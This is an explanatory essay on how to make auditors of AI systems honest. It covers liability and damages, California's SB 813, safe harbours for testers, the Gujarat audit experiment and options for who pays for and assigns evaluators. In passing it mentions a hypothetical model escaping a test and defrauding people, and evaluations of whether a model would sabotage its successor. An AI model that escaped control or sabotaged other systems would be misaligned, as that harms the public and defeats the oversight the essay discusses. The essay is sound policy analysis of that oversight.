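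A developer sued over harm caused by its AI might also try to put part of the blame on the auditor that approved the system. GovBuddy's *AB 316* (2025) gives the text of a California law that stops developers and users of AI from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still present evidence that another person or organisation was partly at fault, which could include the auditor.

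### How far damages raise S

The hypothetical auditor from earlier sections has an L of $4 million, a p of 10% and, before any damages, an S of $20 million. Honesty is more profitable only if S exceeds $40 million, so a court would have to make the auditor itself pay more than $20 million in damages.

An auditor can't pay more than it has. The table assumes that the auditor has no insurance and that a court orders it to pay for the whole harm whenever somebody discovers its silence.

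| Auditor's own assets | Harm to others | Damages it actually pays | Total S | Expected penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | $25 million | $2.5 million |
| $5 million | $1 billion | $5 million | $25 million | $2.5 million |
| $30 million | $5 million | $5 million | $25 million | $2.5 million |
| $30 million | $1 billion | $30 million | $50 million | $5 million |

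Staying silent is more profitable in every row except the last. The auditor with $5 million loses no more from a disaster 200 times as large, because it cannot pay out more than it has. Economists call such a defendant "judgment-proof". AI auditing is especially prone to this problem because the worst harms that frontier evaluators look for could far exceed the assets of any evaluation organisation.

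Insurance does more to compensate victims than to deter negligence. If a $50 million policy covers a negligent audit, the auditor pays only what the policy doesn't cover, plus any increase in its future premiums. An insurer that could tell careful auditors from careless ones might restore some of the incentive to be careful by charging the careless ones more. Policies usually exclude deliberate fraud, so an auditor that knowingly hid a flaw could still lose everything it owned, but its victims might collect very little.

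A non-profit evaluator with $3 million in reserves could pay only 0.3% of a $1 billion loss. The risk of closure might worry its staff, but a $3 million claim would threaten closure just as much as a $1 billion one. Coffee's cap, a multiple of the revenue an auditor earns from its client, would be zero for an evaluator that takes no fees from the developer. Such an evaluator would also have no fee to cover its legal risk, so it might reasonably decline to examine the most dangerous models.

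Damages, like other penalties, do little to reduce bias that an auditor doesn't notice in itself. But negligence law may help indirectly. If courts came to expect a second expert to read each draft, auditing firms would have a reason to arrange a second reading even when confident in their own judgement.

### What lawsuits did to financial auditing

Some good evidence suggests that financial auditors are stricter when they face more legal risk. American law comes close to strict liability when a company first offers shares to the public, because an auditor whose certified accounts contain a serious error must prove that it investigated properly. Venkataraman, Weber and Willenborg (2008) compared the audits companies had before going public with their later ones, which carried less legal risk. The earlier audits cost more and appeared to be of higher quality. But a company going public also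 gets extra scrutiny from banks and lawyers, which may explain part of the difference.

The rules on auditor liability that grew out of *Ultramares* vary between American states. Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans (2016) found that auditors were more likely to warn that a struggling client might go out of business if the client was in a state with broader auditor liability. Geiger and Raghunandan (2001) found that after Congress restricted securities lawsuits in 1995, companies that went bankrupt were less likely to have received such a warning from their auditors beforehand.

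More warnings don't necessarily mean better audits. Most companies that receive one survive the following year, so auditors may issue some warnings mainly to protect themselves. An AI evaluator worried about lawsuits could likewise write that it can't rule out serious misuse of any model it tests. This would be true and hard to sue over, but it wouldn't help anyone decide whether to release a particular model.

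Some changes in liability have had no visible effect. Lennox and Li (2012) studied British accounting firms that switched to a legal form that protects partners' personal assets, and found little sign that their audits got worse. Partners may already have relied on insurance, or cared more about their reputations than about the small chance of losing their homes.

Lawsuits also had drawbacks. Laventhol & Horwath, the seventh-largest American accounting firm, filed for bankruptcy in 1990 while facing more than 100 lawsuits. The six largest firms reported that legal claims had cost them 9% of their American accounting and auditing revenue in 1991, though they were campaigning for limits on liability at the time. Shu (2000) found that auditors were more likely to resign when a client's legal risk increased. If AI auditors behaved the same way, the developers who most need a good auditor would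 have trouble finding one.

Lawsuits were not the main reason there are so few big accounting firms. The number fell from eight at the start of 1989 to four by the end of 2002. Three were lost to mergers, which the firms pursued mostly to gain size and international reach, and Arthur Andersen closed after a criminal case. The risk of damages may have discouraged smaller firms from competing for large clients.

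### The case against strict liability for AI auditors

Very few people have proposed strict liability for AI auditors, and Langenbucher rejects it for several reasons, some much stronger than others.

Experts still disagree about what words like "fairness" and "explainability" mean, while financial auditors have fairly settled ideas of when an error is serious. An AI auditor could honestly call a system fair and lose in court years later under a different definition. That is a good reason not to impose strict liability for broad verdicts. But if an auditor reports a gap of three percentage points and a correct calculation from the same data gives six, a court can identify the error without defining fairness. Unsettled standards cause at least as much trouble for negligence claims, because a court must decide what a careful auditor would have done.

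Langenbucher also argues that AI laws are new and vague, which makes lawsuits hard to predict and insurance expensive. This is convincing for now, since insurers have few past claims to base a price on. A cap on liability would reduce the problem, which should also shrink as standards mature.

Lawmakers can attach strict liability to a kind of report instead of a kind of firm. California has already defined a "covered AI audit" without saying which profession must do it. AI auditors range from consultants to notified bodies, with no single equivalent of the company auditor, but this is a less convincing reason to think strict liability can't work.

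New auditing firms have no reputation to lose, and Langenbucher recognises that some may find it profitable to issue overly positive certificates. This supports liability, since the law would supply a penalty that the market doesn't. However, new firms also tend to have few assets, so damages would deter them less than they would deter established firms.

The best objection to making an auditor pay for every harm a product causes is that this would punish it for problems it had no chance of finding. The public may read a certificate about bias as approval of the whole product, even though the auditor had access only to the data it needed for that one question. The developer knows much more and can usually fix a flaw more cheaply. An auditor liable for every harm might also demand expensive and unnecessary tests. But an auditor always controls what it says about its own work. A narrower rule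 could make it liable for false statements about which tests it ran, what they found and what evidence it lacked, which would cover most cases of deliberate silence.

Langenbucher would rely on disclosure and governance instead. Auditors would publish their general methods and standards, and report each client's result as a short certificate or score. Accreditation and independence rules like those for notified bodies would apply to them. Each client would have a body, similar to an audit committee, to work with the auditor and help lawyers, engineers and directors understand one another.

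Publishing methods would help other experts find weak tests, but outsiders who saw only a certificate or score would be unlikely to notice that an auditor had softened a finding for a particular client. In New York, researchers discovered the missing data and made-up scores because employers had to publish more than a pass or fail. The proposal therefore needs either much more detailed reports or an inspectorate that can read the full file.

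### A legal shield for certified developers

Some scholars considered holding auditors liable. California considered a bill, SB 813, to reduce developers' liability if they passed an audit. When Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, his office said that developers certified by an approved private body would qualify for "certain legal protections". The bill went through several versions before it became law.

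| Version | What a certificate or audit would do in a lawsuit over harm |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Give a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
| After amendments agreed in April 2025 | Make the court presume that the developer took due care, unless there was evidence to the contrary |
| January 2026 | Nothing specific |
| Amendments of July 2026 and the final law | Count as relevant evidence, without settling the case |

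*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives the fullest argument for such a shield. Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, which sponsored SB 813 and hoped to become a certifier. He proposed that developers who voluntarily met a higher standard of care should be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. He argued that victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and that AI will be a similarly basic technology. He added that a court could treat almost any misuse as foreseeable, because people can use intelligence for almost anything. Ball also thought that courts compensate people inefficiently, since only about half the money awarded in such cases reaches the victims.

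The comparison with phone companies is limited because a developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests. Ball himself says that developers are often better placed than the police to prevent large-scale misuse. His proposed liability shield was also much narrower than the one in the March 2025 bill. It would have kept developers liable if, for example, a model escaped from a test and began defrauding people.

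The Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family couldn't sue the company or the developer for negligence. The committee expected developers to do the minimum needed for a certificate and then stop looking for new dangers. It also expected competing certifiers to lower their standards to attract clients, and the only penalty they would face is losing their official designation.

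Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of lawyers who represent injured people, argued that the shield was unnecessary because a developer could already tell a court that it had followed good independent standards. The group also said victims shouldn't lose their rights because of poor standards. Industry groups opposed the bill as well, despite the protection it offered. The California Chamber of Commerce complained about undefined terms such as "heightened care", and TechNet thought companies would have too little say.

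The April amendments partly addressed the critics' objections. A certificate would have protected only the developer, not a company using its product, and a victim could have overcome the presumption with evidence. The Senate Committee on Appropriations still described the bill as creating a shield. By January 2026, the Senate floor analysis listed no legal protection among the bill's provisions. The clause on evidence appeared in amendments that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described in July, and it remained in the final law.

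The original shield would have put more pressure on certifiers. If a certificate saved a developer $50 million in expected damages, the developer would have a strong reason to leave any certifier that might refuse to grant one. The attorney general could have revoked a certifier's designation after a certified model caused significant harm, which would have raised S. But the revocation would often have come years after the developer had switched to a more lenient certifier.

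Under the final law, an audit can help either the developer or the victim. The developer can cite an audit done under a recognised standard, and the victim's lawyers can ask what the auditor failed to test or why the developer ignored a warning. A lenient auditor might therefore have to defend its work in public. But a developer that fears a damaging report could choose not to order an audit, since GovBuddy's text of the law states that audits are voluntary.

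### Safe harbours for testers

A safe harbour is a promise, by law or by a company, that people who follow certain rules won't face legal action. Good-faith testers want one because looking for flaws can resemble an attack. In 2016 Christian Sandvig, who had proposed using fake accounts to test algorithms for discrimination, joined other researchers in challenging America's computer crime law because they feared prosecution for breaking websites' terms of service. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that breaking those terms wasn't a crime under that law, and in 2022 the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers.

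Neither decision stops a company from suing a researcher for breach of contract or closing the researcher's account. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising, saying they had collected data without permission. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, therefore asks AI companies to promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts.

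Brundage and colleagues recommend that policymakers and developers create safe harbours for research and auditing. These would protect only auditors who follow established good practice, and the recommendation aims to avoid a "liability gap". A well-drafted safe harbour would protect testers from claims by the company they examine, which lowers L and makes it safer to report bad news. It would not protect them from claims by people who relied on a careless report, because that would lower S and make it less risky to keep quiet.

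Safe harbours mostly help people who test public products. An evaluator inside an AI company has usually signed a confidentiality agreement, so a safe harbour would have to override parts of that contract to help much. The safe harbour could stop a developer from suing over a harsh report, but the developer could still refuse access to its next model.

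## Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

Credentials, inspections and damages all leave a developer free to replace its auditor next year. In the independence section's calculation, they raise p or S but barely change L, what the auditor loses by angering the client. A more direct remedy is to stop the audited company from choosing and paying its auditor. Regulators have rarely tried this, but researchers tested it in a large experiment in India.

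### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the state pollution regulator. Auditors needed relevant degrees, had to renew their certification every two years and couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an auditor who filed false reports.

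Gujarat already had credentials, rotation and a penalty, but the audits were close to worthless. Plants that reported a price paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200.

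Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 plants that qualified for these audits around the state's two largest cities. For two years, 233 randomly chosen plants followed new rules and the other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

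1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees ($900), enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

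Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old rules. Auditors there had reported 93% of airborne particle readings as within the legal limit, but the colleges found only 41% within it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the colleges did. Under the new rules, the gap was about 80% smaller, at roughly five points.

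Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules. The scheme therefore didn't work simply by attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than in the comparison group, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group raise this figure, and limiting the influence of extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Almost all the improvement came from the worst polluters, which were the most likely to face severe penalties if auditors reported their pollution accurately. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator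 threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% of the time for pollution just over the limit.

The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all four. The sample was too small to test the parts separately, and Duflo and colleagues argue that they depend on one another. If a fund pays the auditor but the plant still chooses, the plant will choose a lenient one. If repeat readings were the only change, auditors would still win business by being known as lenient. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the measurements may make up the readings.

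The bonus can't explain the whole effect, because auditors reported higher pollution from the first season, before anyone had offered a bonus. But reported pollution jumped again when the bonus began, and only at plants under the new rules. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old rules after the colleges had unexpectedly checked one of their clients there. Nobody randomised the timing of the bonus, so this evidence is weaker than the main result.

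Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They also warn that two years may be too short to reveal new forms of cheating, such as collusion between auditors and the people who check them.

### When honesty costs almost nothing

The hypothetical auditor from earlier sections would lose $4 million by angering its client (L) and $20 million in a scandal (S), and has a 10% chance of discovery (p). Suppose a regulator assigns the auditor to the client for a fixed term. The client can't dismiss it, so L falls to, say, $100,000, the cost of a long argument. Honesty then pays as long as p is above 0.5%. If p stays at 10%, S only needs to be just over $1 million.

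This is why the reform could work where the earlier penalties failed. But assignment can also lower S. The $20 million was the value of other clients who would leave after a scandal, and assigned clients can't leave, so the auditor would lose them only if whoever makes the assignments stopped using it. A body that divided audits equally among all certified auditors would remove the reward for leniency, but also most of the penalty for it.

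L can also rise again if the client offers the auditor a bribe, a consulting contract or a job, so an assigned auditor still needs rules against taking other work from the client.

Much of the false reporting in Gujarat must have been deliberate, since auditors reported measurements they hadn't taken. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about evaluators who sincerely read ambiguous results in the client's favour. In laboratory experiments, people's judgement shifted once they knew whose side they were on, so evaluators should also be less prone to this bias if the client doesn't hire them. Those who share an office with the client's staff would probably still have some of it.

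AI evaluations are also much harder to re-check than measurements of a chimney's emissions, which a second laboratory can repeat and compare. Two good evaluators may disagree about whether a model would sabotage its successor, even if neither was lenient.

### Who would choose and who would pay

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having frontier AI companies pay for their own audits, including money from insurers, regulators' funds, large customers and industry levies. They don't recommend any of them yet because there is so little evidence, and call for research instead. The table adds philanthropy and government staff, and separates who pays the auditor from who chooses it because one can change without the other.

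| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | Who gains a hold over the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy and common fund | Developers, through the fund | Still the developer, unless the rules say otherwise | Whoever runs the fund |
| Appointment by a regulator | The developer or a fund | The regulator | The regulator |
| Insurance | The insurer, out of premiums | The insurer, though the developer chooses the insurer | The insurer |
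| Large customers | Customers | Customers | Customers |
| Philanthropy | Donors | Nobody; the evaluator offers and the developer accepts | Donors |
| Government staff | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | The government | Ministers and senior officials |

### A levy and an outside appointment

A small levy could raise a lot of money. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in the U.S. House in July, defines a "very large" frontier developer partly as one that has spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. A 0.5% levy on that spending would raise at least $50 million per company. Five such companies would contribute at least $250 million over the three years, far more than the $71 million in commitments that METR reported in August.

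If developers controlled the fund together, they could cut off its money after an embarrassing report, as the American accountants' institute did in 2000 when it refused to pay for reviews of the big firms. A compulsory levy paid to a public body would prevent that. But a levy does little for independence if each developer still picks its own auditor, because the auditor would lose the same income if the developer dropped it.

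Appointment is therefore the more important half of the reform, and Gujarat provides the best evidence for it. Duflo and colleagues knew of no existing market in which the auditee didn't hire its auditor directly, though English local government comes close to being an exception. Public Sector Audit Appointments, a company owned by the councils' national association, chooses auditors and sets fees for nearly all councils, so a council can't sack an auditor who criticises its accounts. But by the September 2023 deadline, auditors had finished only about 1% of the previous financial year's audits, partly because of low fees and a shortage of qualified staff. Fees rose by roughly 150% for the following year's audits.

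Frontier AI would have a worse shortage of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If only four organisations can test a model for loss of control, and two of them have ties to the developer, a random draw has a 50% chance of picking one with ties. The regulator could still choose the auditor, but it would have to pay well and consider who will be available in three years.

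Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer works, so reassigning them every year would waste effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor has high starting costs. A single term of perhaps four years, with no renewal, would let an evaluator learn the company's systems without needing to win another contract from the company.

The obstacle may be political. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Senate voted for a plan for a board to assign rating agencies to complicated bonds. Congress replaced it with a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted the plan. Auditees have a strong interest in continuing to choose their own auditors, and the public hardly notices who makes the choice.

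Current American proposals mostly leave the choice with the developer. The July version of the FRONTIER Act requires large developers to retain a third party every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Developers may pay this auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other. For the separate and broader assessments of the very largest developers, a federal official would license independent verification organisations (IVOs), which would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be unacceptably dangerous, but not if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This rule is clever because it raises S for silence and protects an IVO that speaks up, but it doesn't lower L.

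Anthropic's draft bill takes a similar approach to payment. According to Politico's account, relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent danger within 72 hours. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since promised to revise the draft, but critics mainly objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

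### Insurers

An insurer that covers the harm an AI system causes will lose money if it believes a lenient audit report, so Brundage and colleagues think insurers are natural buyers of audits. Two of the paper's many co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which sells such insurance.

That company publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that covers subjects including security, safety, reliability and data protection. An auditor checks a client's agents against the standard, and the result helps the insurer decide whether to cover them and at what price. The insurer gains considerable influence over the auditor because it writes the standard and relies on the report. The insurer wants to avoid claims but also to sell policies, and a young insurer may collect premiums for years before the claims arrive. The client can also look for an insurer with an easier audit. There is little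 public evidence yet on whether agents that pass do less harm.

Older kinds of insurance offer mixed evidence. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began inspecting the boilers it insured in the 1860s, when explosions were common. Explosions later became much rarer, though better steel and stricter laws also contributed. Insurance against hacking is less encouraging. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues reported in 2019 that many American policies charged a flat rate or adjusted it only for things like the customer's revenue and industry. A company with poor security could therefore pay the same premium as a careful one.

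Insurers may sensibly prefer a cheap check because they don't pay for the whole harm. Suppose a policy pays out at most $50 million, and a thorough audit would cut the chance of a $1 billion disaster from 3% to 1%. The audit would save the insurer an expected $1 million and society as a whole an expected $20 million. If it costs $2 million more than a questionnaire, the insurer will choose the questionnaire.

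Insurance is likely to work best for frequent, moderate losses, such as those caused by a customer service agent that promises refunds it shouldn't. It is poorly suited to the rare catastrophes that frontier evaluators worry about. Insurers have been asking regulators whether they may exclude AI risks from ordinary policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly and to require frontier developers that sell to the state to have explicit cover for AI risks. Without such a requirement, a developer can avoid an insurer's audit by not buying insurance.

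### Customers and donors

A customer who pays for an audit wants to know whether the product works. Credit ratings provide some evidence that it matters who pays. A study by Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

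Investors used to pay for most credit ratings. Around 1970 the big American agencies began charging borrowers instead, and a common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share reports without paying. AI audits paid for by customers would have the same problem. If one hospital pays to have a diagnostic tool examined, other hospitals will want to read the report without paying.

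Customers also care mainly about harm to themselves. A hospital has good reason to check that a tool works on its own patients, but little reason to check whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon. A car owner at an emissions test is in a similar position, because other people breathe most of the exhaust.

Governments are the customers most likely to overcome both problems, since they buy on a large scale and have duties to the wider public. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their contracts, with the strictest requirements for areas such as health and defence. A government that did this could also name the auditor.

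Philanthropy already pays for some of the best frontier evaluation, including most of METR's work. Donors can fund research into dangers that no customer would pay to investigate, but they have views of their own. A donor who has spent years warning about AI might dislike a reassuring report as much as a developer dislikes an alarming one, and the evaluator would then risk losing its next grant. Several donors with different opinions, giving unrestricted money for several years at a time, would be better than one large funder. Nobody has run anything like the Gujarat experiment on donor-funded evaluators, so the evidence is mostly their published reports.

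### Government evaluators

The most ambitious proposal in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would embed government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the bill in late 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two rivals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised version of the FRONTIER Act, both of which rely on independent verification organisations.

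Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Companies would also face civil penalties for violations, and states could pass stricter laws, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). This is the only one of the three bills with formal support from both parties, since Maloy is a Republican and the other two sponsors are Democrats.

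An AI company couldn't dismiss these evaluators, cut their pay or decline to invite them back. American nuclear power plants are already inspected in a similar way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission bases its own inspectors at each plant, reassigns them after at most seven years and recovers most of its costs through compulsory fees. Its rules give the inspectors the same access as regular plant employees. METR has roughly the same access at Anthropic, but by invitation.

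Nuclear regulation also shows that a company's interests can influence government staff even when the company can't choose its regulator. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. The commission had considered ordering the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but let it run until February. The commission's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the owner's financial losses had strongly influenced that decision. Government inspections also seemed to be failing in Gujarat, which was partly why the High Court brought in private auditors.

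Politicians would gain power over evaluators. An administration could go easy on a company it liked, punish one it didn't, or discourage findings that might slow the country's AI industry. This is a serious worry because the federal government's AI testing centre lost its director and stopped publishing its research in 2026. According to a summary of the June draft from the Office of Congressman Obernolte, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the centre's director, so the centre would remain exposed to political pressure. Fixed terms for the director and a duty to publish findings would help, as would outside evaluators with enough access to disagree in public.

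The centre may find it harder to recruit experts than to pay them. The June draft would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, plus fees from large developers and IVOs, and let it pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. If each specialist cost $500,000 a year with overheads, $100 million would pay for 200 people, which is a large share of everyone who does this work today.

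The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* uses a related argument to defend private verifiers. Nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a model safe, so the science has to develop quickly, and a licensed private sector could attract more investment and talent than one government office. This is a good reason to have several evaluators with different methods, but it doesn't justify letting developers choose among them, because a regulator could license private verifiers and assign them to developers.

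Timing is another weakness. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost immediately. The White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. If the bill passed, companies would already have spent well over a year with auditors they picked themselves by the time its evaluators arrived.

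### The company still holds the records

Changing who pays an auditor doesn't give it access, because a developer can still turn away an evaluator funded entirely by a donor. Americans for Responsible Innovation and other campaign groups made this point in a September letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). They welcomed the companies' voluntary promises of transparency but argued that the companies decide how far these go, and asked Congress to make independent audits compulsory.

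Gujarat's auditors had less trouble because, by law, a plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Even so, about 30% of the plants in the experiment submitted no report in a given year, under both the old rules and the new ones. Some had closed or disputed that they needed an audit, but others risked the penalties. Very dirty plants seem to have been among the most likely not to submit a report.

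A developer that had no say in choosing its auditor may well be less forthcoming than one that invited the auditor in. Developers are unlikely to refuse an auditor outright, but they could hand over records late, leave a relevant training run off the list or send a lawyer to every interview. Even an auditor with a legal right to see everything may not know what to ask for, so it still depends on staff who are willing to explain things.

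The law can give developers a financial reason to cooperate with auditors. The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If the rules treated missing evidence as a reason to withhold approval, a developer that withheld evidence would lose sales for every week of delay, and the auditor would no longer have to ask for access as a favour. But the developer would also have much more reason to pressure the officials who grant approval and appoint the auditors.
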